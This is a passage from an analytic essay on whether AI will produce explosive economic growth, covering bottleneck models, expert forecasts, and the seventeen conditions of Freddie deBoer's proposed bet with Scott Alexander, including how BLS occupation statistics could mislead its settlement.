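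These ceilings hold only if the other tasks get no extra workers. But people who lose their jobs to AI can move to work that AI can't do. In the 30 percent example, if all the displaced workers and equipment were just as useful elsewhere, *z* would also rise to 1.43. Total output would then be 1.43 × 1.43, or about 2.04 times its present level, and growth over the decade would average 7.4 percent a year. That is still below 10 percent, but about twice the original figure.

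The real ceiling probably lies between the two, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, laid-off office workers rarely find other kinds of work. Workers who stay unemployed don't help relieve the bottlenecks, so when automation is only partial, mass unemployment works against very fast growth.

### What happens when AI automates more of the economy

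People who expect explosive growth can accept this arithmetic but reject the assumption that the automated share stays at 30 percent. The table shows how the ceiling changes as the share rises, again assuming no extra workers in the remaining tasks.

| Share of today's economy with unlimited productivity | Maximum output, elasticity 0.5 | Extra growth a year over a decade | Maximum output, elasticity 0.3 | Extra growth a year over a decade |
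|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times today's | 3.6% | 1.17 times today's | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 7.2% | 1.35 times | 3.0% |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 12.8% | 1.68 times | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 times | 25.9% | 2.68 times | 10.4% |
| 95% | 20 times | 34.9% | 3.61 times | 13.7% |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI would have to automate 61 percent of tasks for automation alone to produce growth of 10 percent a year for a decade. At an elasticity of 0.3, it would have to automate 89 percent. Economists don't know what the elasticity would be in an economy full of AI. At 1 or more, the ceiling on output disappears even if AI automates only one task.

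The largest gains come from automating the last few tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, going from 90 to 95 percent of tasks automated doubles the ceiling on output. Charles Jones concludes from this that the large gains will take a long time to arrive, since growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of tasks.

The historical record partly supports him. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. By their estimate, 87 percent of productivity growth after 1950 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks. So automation has spread for decades without growth exploding. But this evidence is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti got the automation estimates by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each period, a measurement they call "heroic".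 They also estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures in which automation continues and also speeds up research. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which can't literally happen.

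Even the fast simulation is roughly compatible with the view that growth will stay below 10 percent for the next 10 to 15 years. It starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the usual rate, so its dates are probably too early. But it doesn't support the view that growth will stay near 2 percent forever. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

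Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to automate the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that AI will exceed human productivity by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and he thinks Jones's own model would then produce the fast growth he predicts.

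The blogger's argument assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work. This is a big assumption, because even after a robot can rewire one building, manufacturers still have to make it cheap and reliable and build millions of them. Four years seems very short for that, though the sceptics' "several decades" is also a guess.

### Permits, politics and old equipment

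Better robots would probably not change Caplan's mind. In the post announcing his growth bet with Barnett, he argues that any technology faces hundreds of real-world bottlenecks in resources, distribution, engineering and politics. He considers the political ones the hardest to overcome. Builders may have to wait a decade for the right permits, and he blames an accumulation of small restrictions for holding back nuclear power for eight decades. Governments could slow AI in the same way without banning it. Caplan doubts that an AI could talk regulators into approving everything, because he thinks there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be, and he notes that regulators could ask an AI to help them resist.

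He overstates his case when he asks how world output could "more than double in a year" under such rules, since the threshold in his bet is only 30 percent growth. Slow permits also restrict construction much more than they restrict software. But an economy growing at 30 percent a year would need many new power stations and factories, which require permits.

One of Caplan's readers answered that countries that refuse to change could be outcompeted. This could well happen over several decades, but it would not quickly produce 30 percent growth in gross world product. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output removed every restriction while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year. That country's economy would have to grow by about 110 percent in a year for world output to grow by 30 percent. Political resistance is therefore a stronger argument against explosive growth worldwide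 than against a boom in one country.

Benjamin Jones makes the political argument more carefully: fast growth makes existing equipment and skills worthless, and the people who own them fight back. If something much better than the aeroplane came along, airlines and pilots would both have reasons to block it. Most of the world's people live in countries that have failed to make full use of existing technology, where consumption is a fifth to a twentieth of that in the richest countries, and in some cases a hundredth. Governments also struggle to help displaced workers even at ordinary rates of growth.

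Some delays would remain even if nobody objected. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, says that even if AI invented any number of cancer drugs, they would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. He is another sceptic about growth who nevertheless expects AI to be as big as the industrial revolution.

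Benjamin Jones also rejects one of Davidson's historical arguments. Davidson reasoned that growth had already increased tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold increase, to 30 percent, had some precedent. But the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and by the same logic 300 percent growth would have precedent. Jones thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

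He then calculates that growth of 30 percent a year would make people about 1,000 times richer after 25 years, though the exact figure is closer to 700. Americans today are about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation, so the coming generation would have to achieve all the economic progress in human history several times over. New infrastructure and equipment would have to appear just as fast.

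Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point, but he thought the argument still had some force. An economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. He also suggested ways the world could get much richer without rebuilding everything. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world output per person is about $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, output per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent growth. AI systems could also provide excellent medical advice, teaching and therapy in almost unlimited amounts, with qualified humans approving the work where the law requires it.

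The $1 million example is less persuasive than the one about AI experts. Much of what very rich people buy is other people's time or land in desirable places, and there isn't enough of either for everyone to buy as much. Cheap expert advice wouldn't be scarce in this way, at least at first. Davidson concedes that spending on it would eventually fall as a share of the economy, as spending on food did, but he expects very large gains before then.

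### What economists and forecasters expect

The largest direct comparison of opinion on these questions favours the sceptics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 academic economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

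The survey described three possible levels of AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. In all three, AI can do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do now, but businesses haven't necessarily adopted it.

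The median forecast in each of the five groups was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. That is above the usual official and private projections of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run, but far below 10 percent. On average, the economists gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but they expected slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure to limit its effects. They also pointed to the record of earlier technologies.

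Karger and colleagues report that experts forecast growth of around 4 percent under the rapid scenario, while economists forecast 3.5 percent. The experts also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of that decline, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. These changes would be large but not unprecedented. The US economy grew about that fast after the Second World War, and participation was that low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

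The growth forecast looks surprisingly low for such powerful AI. If growth ran at 3.5 percent instead of 2 percent from 2026 to 2050, output in 2050 would be about 43 percent higher. Automating only 30 percent of the economy would produce the same gain in the bottleneck calculation with an elasticity of 0.5. Economists who give this forecast must expect very slow adoption, very tight bottlenecks, or both. They may be right, but a survey of their beliefs can't test that.

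Medians also leave out the possibilities that matter most for a bet. A forecaster could think 2.5 percent growth is the most likely outcome and still see a 10 percent chance of explosive growth. The economists' forecasts were much more spread out under the rapid scenario than overall.

Many forecasters also expect the most capable AI to arrive fairly late. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. If the panel is right, there is a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within the 10 to 15 years that Moll and Imas consider, which end between 2036 and 2041. Moll and Imas's confidence must therefore rest mainly on the economic bottlenecks.

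Better information about AI's progress might not lead the two sides to agree. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they differed on how soon such AI would exist.

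## A seventeen-condition wager on a normal American economy

People who disagree about how powerful AI will become can settle a bet by looking at the economy. In February 2026 the essayist and AI sceptic Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Alexander declined that date and proposed a later one.

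A reader of Astral Codex Ten copied part of the offer into a discussion thread, including deBoer's reasons for picking Alexander. Alexander is enthusiastic about AI, put his name to the AI 2027 scenario, and is interested in prediction markets, which rest on the idea that people predict better with money at stake. DeBoer added that his own existence increasingly irritated Alexander.

The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer's reasons for using economic measures. Like other bettors, deBoer wants to avoid vague terms such as AGI or "the Singularity" (a point at which AI progress becomes so fast that life changes beyond recognition), because they let people change the criteria later. He argues that if AI is about to revolutionise everything, the data should show it somewhere, perhaps in mass job losses, a productivity boom, collapsing pay for office workers or an extreme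 concentration of wealth.

DeBoer also appeals to history. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a machine-made summary of an interview, he points out that US output and productivity grow about as fast today as in the mid-1990s, before the internet and the smartphone took hold. He recalls that in 1998 an eminent geneticist told his class that the Human Genome Project would make doctors obsolete within a decade.

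### The conditions

DeBoer wins only if all seventeen conditions hold. The table converts changes over the three years into yearly rates. The last column comes from Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"…*, where people bet play money on each condition separately. A price of 89 percent means traders as a group put the chance at roughly 89 percent.

| What must be true on 14 February 2029 | Limit as a yearly rate | Manifold price, April 2026 |
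|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | – | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force | – | 87% |
| No official occupational category has lost 50% or more of its jobs | −20.6% | 71% |
| Real GDP has changed by between −30% and +35% | −11.2% to +10.5% | 86% |
| Nonfarm labour productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% in total | +6.3% for the total | 78% |
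| The S&P 500 share index has changed by between −60% and +225% | −26.3% to +48.1% | 87% |
| Consumer price inflation has averaged between −2% and +18% a year | As stated | 89% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | – | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | – | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35% | −13.4% | 87% |
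| Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by at most 45% | −18.1% | 85% |
| The median real wage in computer and mathematical occupations has fallen by at most 60% | −26.3% | 92% |
| Workers with a bachelor's degree earn at least 30% more than those with only a high school education | – | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | – | 92% |
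| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | – | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | – | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | −15.7% | 89% |

Several conditions name no data source. Economists' estimates of the top 1 percent's share of income, for example, vary with how they treat taxes and benefits. Because the limits are so generous, the choice of source would matter only if a result fell close to one of them.

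The limit on GDP looks like the main test of explosive growth. The economy could grow by 10 percent a year for three years, a pace that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely, and still stay inside it. But the productivity condition is much tighter. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so output can rise by 35 percent while productivity rises by 20 percent only if people work 12.5 percent more hours:

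1.35 / 1.20 = 1.125.

If total hours don't change, growth above about 6.3 percent a year would push productivity past the 20 percent limit, and deBoer would lose. This figure is approximate because the official productivity measure leaves out farms and government. With layoffs, slower growth would be enough. If hours fell by 10 percent, productivity would reach the limit with output only 8 percent higher, or about 2.6 percent growth a year. DeBoer could therefore lose the bet because of mass layoffs, even if unemployment stayed well below 18 percent and GDP grew at an ordinary pace.

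Anthropic's extreme scenario, described earlier, shows how much this condition matters. At that scenario's growth rates, output at the start of 2029 would be about 20 percent above its mid-2026 level. Unemployment would not reach 11.9 percent until a year later. Both figures are comfortably within deBoer's limits. But because somewhat fewer people would be working, productivity would probably have risen by slightly more than 20 percent, and he would lose the bet.

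Productivity would have to rise much further before then. According to TBPN Digest, it grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. Three more years at that rate would raise it by a total of 8.3 percent.

### Wide bands and the 18 percent line

Many people thought deBoer had made the bet far too easy for himself. On *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a Manifold market on the whole set of conditions, one trader asked for an example of a developed economy that had grown by more than 10 percent in a year since the 1990s when it wasn't recovering from a crisis. The trader wrote that people would notice growth like that in their neighbours' new cars and the better food on their tables. An automated account running on the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 called the conditions "absurdly wide" because unemployment could reach 17 percent and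 deBoer would still win.

DeBoer answered the complaint about unemployment in a comment on Kling's post. He had understood the claim to be that AI was about to put a huge number of people out of work, and a threshold of 18 percent is not high by that standard. He added that unemployment had reached 15 percent about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He found it difficult to set thresholds that would keep him from losing the bet because of some other kind of catastrophe.

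The 15 percent figure comes from the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. TBPN Digest wrongly places it in the 2008 financial crisis, after which unemployment peaked at 10 percent.

DeBoer needed this protection because his conditions never mention AI. He presented the wager as one about AI, but he could also lose it because of a war, a pandemic or a financial collapse. He could have excluded disasters that AI did not cause and set tighter limits, but someone would then have had to decide what caused a slump. DeBoer had chosen economic statistics to avoid such arguments.

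Setting the line at 18 percent creates a large risk of missing a serious effect of AI on unemployment. Amodei warned of unemployment between 10 and 20 percent. If AI raised the rate to 15 percent in February 2029, he would have been right and the condition would still hold.

A yearly average, which Grilo and Manheim used, would have protected deBoer at a much lower threshold. His condition applies only to the unemployment rate on the settlement date, so a brief spike in 2027 wouldn't count against him, but one in early 2029 would. The yearly average was about 8 percent in 2020 and just under 10 percent in 2010, so it stayed below 10 percent both in the pandemic and after the financial crisis. A 10 percent limit would also have covered nearly all of Amodei's range.

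### The occupational condition

The trader who asked about growth also raised the opposite objection, that Alexander could win on the occupational condition alone, even without any large-scale disruption. The trader called the wager self-contradictory and refused to bet on it.

The word "category" is ambiguous. The official US classification of occupations has 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, and more than 800 detailed occupations. One person on Manifold assumed that deBoer meant the major groups. Another replied that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses "category" for the detailed occupations, and suggested interpreters and translators as one already very vulnerable to AI.

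"No single category" is itself a joint condition, and the number of categories makes an enormous difference. Suppose each category had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs by 2029, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − 0.999²³ ≈ 2.3 percent

for the 23 major groups, but

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55 percent

for 800 detailed occupations. The real chances are neither equal nor independent, and small occupations can shrink for reasons as dull as a change in fashion. But the calculation shows why a condition that sounds like a description of catastrophe could fail in a fairly ordinary economy.

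People who otherwise agree with deBoer noticed this problem. In *zeshen's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one. Kling thought deBoer might have been rash to include it, because some tiny sub-category could fall from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Writing "major group" instead of "category", or setting a minimum number of jobs, would have solved the problem.

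### The chance that all seventeen hold

In April 2026 traders priced the seventeen conditions individually at 71 to 92 percent, so they thought each would probably hold. Multiplying these prices gives only about an 8 percent chance that all seventeen hold. But the market on the whole set, which priced deBoer's chance of winning outright, stood at 60 percent on 18 February and 61 percent on 23 February.

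Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the conditions are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the others fail. Economic conditions are not independent. A slump that pushed unemployment above 18 percent, for example, would also make many people give up looking for work. Traders gave unemployment an 89 percent chance of staying within its limit and labour force participation an 87 percent chance. If the two were independent, the chance that both would hold would be 0.89 × 0.87, or 77 percent. If participation instead fell below its limit every time unemployment rose above its own, both would hold 87 percent of the time.

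A simple model shows how strong this effect can be with seventeen conditions. Suppose there is a one-third chance of an economic upheaval, in which each condition has a 40 percent chance of failing. Without an upheaval, nothing fails. Each condition then holds with a probability of

1 − (1/3 × 0.4) ≈ 87 percent,

which is close to the average Manifold price. At least one condition will almost certainly fail in an upheaval, so the chance that all of them hold is about 67 percent, the chance of no upheaval. Treating the conditions as independent would give about 9 percent.

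The separate prices on their own don't determine the answer. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that condition *i* holds. Whatever the correlations, the probability *P* that all of them hold must satisfy

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *pᵢ*)) ≤ *P* ≤ min(*pᵢ*).

The prices are compatible with any chance from 0 to 71 percent that all the conditions hold. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely condition, the occupational one, because the whole set can't be more likely to hold than any one part of it. The lower limit is zero because the conditions' chances of failure add up to 2.30, which is more than 1.

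This makes the automated account's 85 to 90 percent estimate of deBoer's chances hard to reconcile with the other market. Anyone who accepts that estimate must also think the occupational condition is much more likely to hold than traders believe.

Combining the two markets gives more information. The sum of 2.30 is also the number of conditions that traders expect to fail on average. At a price of 61 percent for the whole set, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one fails. When deBoer loses, the average number of failures must then be

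2.30 / 0.39 ≈ 5.9.

So the prices imply that either all the conditions hold or about six fail together. Mass automation of office work might cause such a joint failure by breaking the limits on productivity, unemployment, labor force participation, white-collar employment and top incomes at once.

The true number is probably lower, because the prices of the safest conditions look too low. A trader who is certain that the Gini coefficient will stay below 0.60 can pay 92 to receive 100 in 2029, a return of about 2.8 percent a year. That gives people little reason to push the price up to 99. One trader on Manifold thought no condition had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, except perhaps the occupational one. This problem affects the market on the whole set less, since a correct bet on deBoer at 61 percent earns about 18 percent a year.

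The occupational condition accounts for much of deBoer's risk of losing. It has a 29 percent chance of failing, so it fails in 0.29/0.39, or about three quarters, of the outcomes in which he loses. Without it, his chance of winning would be somewhere between 61 and 78 percent. The upper limit is the chance that the next weakest condition, productivity, holds.

These calculations combine a February price with April ones, but the two weakest conditions had the same prices, 71 and 78 percent, on Manifold in early March. Unemployment has stayed close to 4 percent since then, which slightly helps deBoer, though it was never the condition most likely to make him lose the bet.

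Whether the bet favors deBoer depends on how someone combines the conditions. DeBoer named no odds, so presumably each man would have staked $5,000, which makes the break-even probability 50 percent. DeBoer could expect to gain $1,100 if his chance of winning were 61 percent, and to lose about $4,200 if it were 8 percent.

### Alexander's counter-offer

Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes Alexander's reply. He wrote that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that such profound economic effects might take a few more years. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

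Precariat Musings describes this as accepting the wager on condition of a longer period, but it was a counter-offer. DeBoer saw it as a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. TBPN Digest reported on 18 February that the bet remained unsettled. DeBoer and Alexander had not agreed on terms, and the Manifold market on the whole set of conditions covers a hypothetical case in which Alexander accepted the original terms.

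The charge of retreating fits other people better than it fits Alexander. In the same week, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. A three-year bet would have been a good test of that claim. Alexander had been more cautious from the start. He points out in *My AI Opinions* that when AI 2027 came out, he said he saw only about a 20 percent chance of events moving that fast. DeBoer was right that Alexander had signed a dramatic forecast, but it was never his median forecast.

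*My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, also shows why the 2029 date would have suited Alexander badly. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He then gives a 25 percent chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after AGI arrives, and a 50 percent chance that it will take less than ten, with regulation as the main reason for delay.

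If these chances are independent, there is about a 6 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and takes over half of knowledge work within three years. Even then, it might not do so until after February 2029. Alexander could win the bet with much less disruption than that, but he would need a 50 percent chance of winning to break even. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s, so even 2036 might be slightly early for him.

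Kling also thinks the date matters more than the thresholds. Leaving aside the occupational condition, he gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning over three years. But he expects many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years, and thinks deBoer's scepticism about AI would then be mistaken even if deBoer had won the bet.

Alexander's "same bet for 2036" would need new thresholds. GDP growth of 35 percent over ten years is only about 3.0 percent a year. Productivity growth of 20 percent over ten years is 1.8 percent a year, well below the rate for 2025, so deBoer could lose after a decade of fairly good but unremarkable growth. To keep the GDP limit at 10.5 percent a year until 2036, the two men would have to raise it from 35 percent to about 172 percent.

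## How far an occupation must shrink to count as evidence

DeBoer's riskiest condition is that no "BLS occupational category" loses half its jobs by 14 February 2029. How hard this is to meet depends on which categories are included and how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts the jobs in them.

### What counts as a category

The official US classification has two more levels between the major groups and the detailed occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification and Coding Structure* (2017). The table shows one branch from top to bottom, with job counts from the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

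| Level | How many | Example | Jobs, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 | Business and financial operations | 10.5 million |
| Minor group | 98 | Business operations specialists | 7.5 million |
| Broad occupation | 459 | Logisticians and project management specialists | 1.3 million |
| Detailed occupation | 867 | Project management specialists | 1.1 million |

Interpreters and translators, the example that came up on Manifold, are a detailed occupation with tens of thousands of employees. They belong to a major group that also includes artists, athletes and journalists. Computer and mathematical work is a whole major group, with 5.0 million jobs in 21 occupations in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2023). Halving it would eliminate 2.5 million jobs, most of them well paid.

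DeBoer may have had something of that size in mind, but his wording suggests otherwise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates* use "occupational categories" to mean the roughly 830 occupations in its yearly survey of employers. (The survey covers slightly fewer than the classification because it leaves out the armed forces and merges some similar jobs.) On a literal reading, deBoer promised that none of these occupations would halve.

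Some of these occupations are tiny. In May 2025, the survey counted 4.3 million home health and personal care aides but only 310 farm labor contractors, who recruit and supply farm workers. If 155 of those contractors lost their jobs, deBoer would lose $5,000 because one job in a million had disappeared. By contrast, a reader of Kling noted that even the smallest major group, farming, has about a million workers. The employer survey would show fewer because it excludes most farms.

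Narrow categories also make it easy to select evidence for a preferred conclusion. *Fact checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a chart that used strong growth in a few small categories as evidence that AI was not hurting office work. Employment in one of them, project management, grew by 26 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, but employment in the major group it belongs to grew by only about 9 percent. Someone looking for a collapse could just as easily pick shrinking categories from the same tables.

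### How often a category would halve by chance

A reader of deBoer called the large number of categories a "multiple-comparisons problem". The table repeats the earlier calculation for other probabilities that a category halves within three years for ordinary reasons, using the 830 occupations and 22 major groups in the employer survey. The figures again assume that the categories are independent.

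| Chance that any one category halves | At least one of 22 | At least one of 830 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 98% |
| 1% | 20% | More than 99.9% |

To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 percent with 830 occupations, each one's chance of halving would have to be less than about 1 in 16,000. The comparison in the table also makes the detailed occupations look more reliable than they are, because a major group averages out the ups and downs of many jobs, so its chance of halving should be much lower than a small occupation's.

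The 29 percent chance of failure on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal" in each of the following* also implies a chance that any given job category will halve. If the traders all had 830 independent occupations in mind, that chance is about 1 in 2,400 for each, from any cause, including AI. If they had 22 major groups in mind, it is about 1 in 64, which seems far too high. The price probably mixes the two readings.

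Independence is a strong assumption, because recessions and pandemics hit many occupations together. Suppose that a shock occurs in one out of ten three-year periods and gives each occupation a 1 percent chance of halving, and that no occupation can halve in the other nine. The average chance is still 0.1 percent per occupation, but the chance that at least one halves is only about 10 percent, because losses occur only in the shock periods. The expected number of halved occupations is 0.83 either way. Correlation therefore makes false alarms less frequent, but each one tends to involve several occupations.

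### A 69 percent fall on paper

The same reader asked how often a category had halved in three years. One trader on Manifold was fairly sure this had happened several times in periods nobody would call disrupted, but had not checked.

The number of legislators fell 69 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The Bureau counted 42,890 legislators in May 2022. Its May 2025 figures include them in a group of 3,720,520 top executives. Subtracting the group's chief executives (204,350) and general and operations managers (3,503,020) leaves about 13,150 legislators.

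| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management specialists | 843,910 | 1,066,670 | +26% |
| Marketing managers | 328,570 | 395,240 | +20% |
| Sales managers | 536,390 | 637,080 | +19% |
| General and operations managers | 3,376,680 | 3,503,020 | +4% |
| Advertising and promotions managers | 22,010 | 21,470 | −2% |
| Legislators | 42,890 | About 13,150 | −69% |
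| All occupations | 147,886,000 | 155,495,730 | +5% |

The fall almost certainly reflects how the survey finds and counts part-time local politicians, since the United States did not abolish two thirds of its elected offices in those years. State and local laws fix the number of seats, and the survey never covered Congress. Still, under a literal reading of deBoer's clause, someone who made the same bet in May 2022 would have lost because of this fall.

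One halving among 830 occupations is a rate of 0.12 percent, slightly above the 0.1 percent in the calculation. If occupations halve independently at that rate, the chance of at least one halving among the 830 is about 63 percent. The 0.12 percent rate is a minimum for 2022 to 2025, since other small occupations may have halved too. A single period also can't establish a long-run base rate.

More periods would help, but few are comparable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new estimation method with the May 2021 figures and finished moving to the current classification at the same time, according to its history of the survey, *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*. That leaves only two three-year comparisons up to May 2025, 2021 to 2024 and 2022 to 2025, and they overlap.

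### Jobs that vanish when the codes change

A change of definitions can easily look like a collapse. In May 2017, for example, the bureau replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader ones because employers found it hard to tell similar jobs apart. All 21 disappeared from the tables, although people were still doing those jobs. Someone judging a bet with deBoer's wording that spanned that date could have counted each one as a 100 percent loss.

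Reclassification can also distort job counts for major groups. The trader on Manifold who looked up the bureau's ten-year projections found that it had expected healthcare support jobs to grow by 23 percent from 2014 to 2024, and that they had grown by 88 percent. Much of that growth came from the 2018 classification, which moved personal care aides, about 2 million jobs, into healthcare support from another major group, personal care and service, though the trader blamed poor forecasting. The same move would have looked like a large loss of jobs in personal care and service.

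The next revision is due during deBoer's bet. Under the tentative schedule in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the government will settle the new structure in 2027 and agencies will begin using it in 2028. The government has proposed keeping the major groups and asked the public whether to merge or change some detailed occupations. In the previous revision, only 382 of the 867 detailed occupations (44 percent) were completely unchanged, according to the Bureau's *What's New in the 2018 SOC* (2017).

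### How the employer survey would miss a real collapse

For these figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics contacts about 187,000 workplaces every May and November. Each yearly estimate combines six rounds, covering about 1.1 million workplaces over three years, so the estimates for May 2025 use answers from as early as November 2022. The bureau pools the rounds to reduce sampling error and to avoid surveying the largest employers more than once every three years. It warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that pooling "limits the usefulness" of the data for tracking changes over time.

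This is a serious problem for a three-year bet. The bureau usually publishes its estimates in the spring of the following year, and the May 2025 figures came out on 15 May 2026. In February 2029 the newest figures should be those for May 2027. They will combine rounds from November 2024 to May 2027, half of which took place before deBoer made his offer.

Suppose an occupation was stable until February 2026 and then shrank at a constant rate, so that exactly half its jobs were gone three years later. If each round counts equally, three rounds in the May 2027 estimate show the old level. The other three, from May 2026, November 2026 and May 2027, show about 94, 84 and 75 percent of it. The published level would be

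(3 + 0.94 + 0.84 + 0.75) / 6 ≈ 0.92.

Employment would have fallen by 50 percent, but the official figures would show a loss of 8 percent. The starting point is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* for May 2024, the newest data when deBoer made his offer. The table below shows how long the two men would have to wait for the official figures to catch up if employment then stayed at half its old level.

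| Estimates used | Likely publication | Official loss |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | Spring 2028 | 8% |
| May 2028 | Spring 2029 | 20% |
| May 2029 | Spring 2030 | 35% |
| May 2030 | Spring 2031 | 45% |
| May 2031 | Spring 2032 | 49% |

Even if every job in the occupation had vanished in March 2026, the May 2027 estimate would show a loss of only 50 percent, just enough for deBoer to lose the bet. Later figures are affected by the new classification. The bureau took three years to phase in each of the last two revisions, and during that time it published figures that mixed old and new codes.

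The calculation simplifies the survey. The bureau updates each workplace's total number of employees from recent payroll tax records, and uses the older answers only to divide that total among occupations. Jobs at a translation agency that closed would therefore disappear from the estimates fairly quickly, but the change could take years to appear if a hospital replaced its interpreters with software and hired more nurses.

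The survey also excludes self-employed people, who do much of the work that deBoer's readers thought most vulnerable, such as writing routine advertising copy and drawing simple illustrations. Thousands of these freelancers could lose their incomes without changing the official count.

A small occupation can trigger the clause by appearing to halve when little has changed, while a large one could really halve and barely move the figures before the bet ends.

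### The monthly household survey

The main alternative is the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. It includes the self-employed and records people's ages. The bureau normally publishes yearly averages for detailed occupations early the next year, so the 2028 averages should appear around the time deBoer's bet ends.

The Current Population Survey samples only about 60,000 households, so its estimates for small occupations are imprecise. Each worker in the sample represents roughly 3,000 workers, so an occupation with 50,000 workers has only about 17 people in the sample in any month. Interviewers return to the same households several times, so a yearly average might rest on about 50 different people. The sampling error is then around 14 percent for one year and around 20 percent for the change between two years.

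At that level of noise, an occupation of 50,000 workers that had not changed in size would have about a 0.6 percent chance of appearing to halve. Among 300 such occupations, at least one would probably appear to do so. For an occupation with 500,000 workers, the error in the change falls to about 6 percent, and a false halving becomes practically impossible. These rough figures suggest that any clause using the household survey needs a minimum occupation size in the hundreds of thousands.

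### How fast automation has removed jobs before

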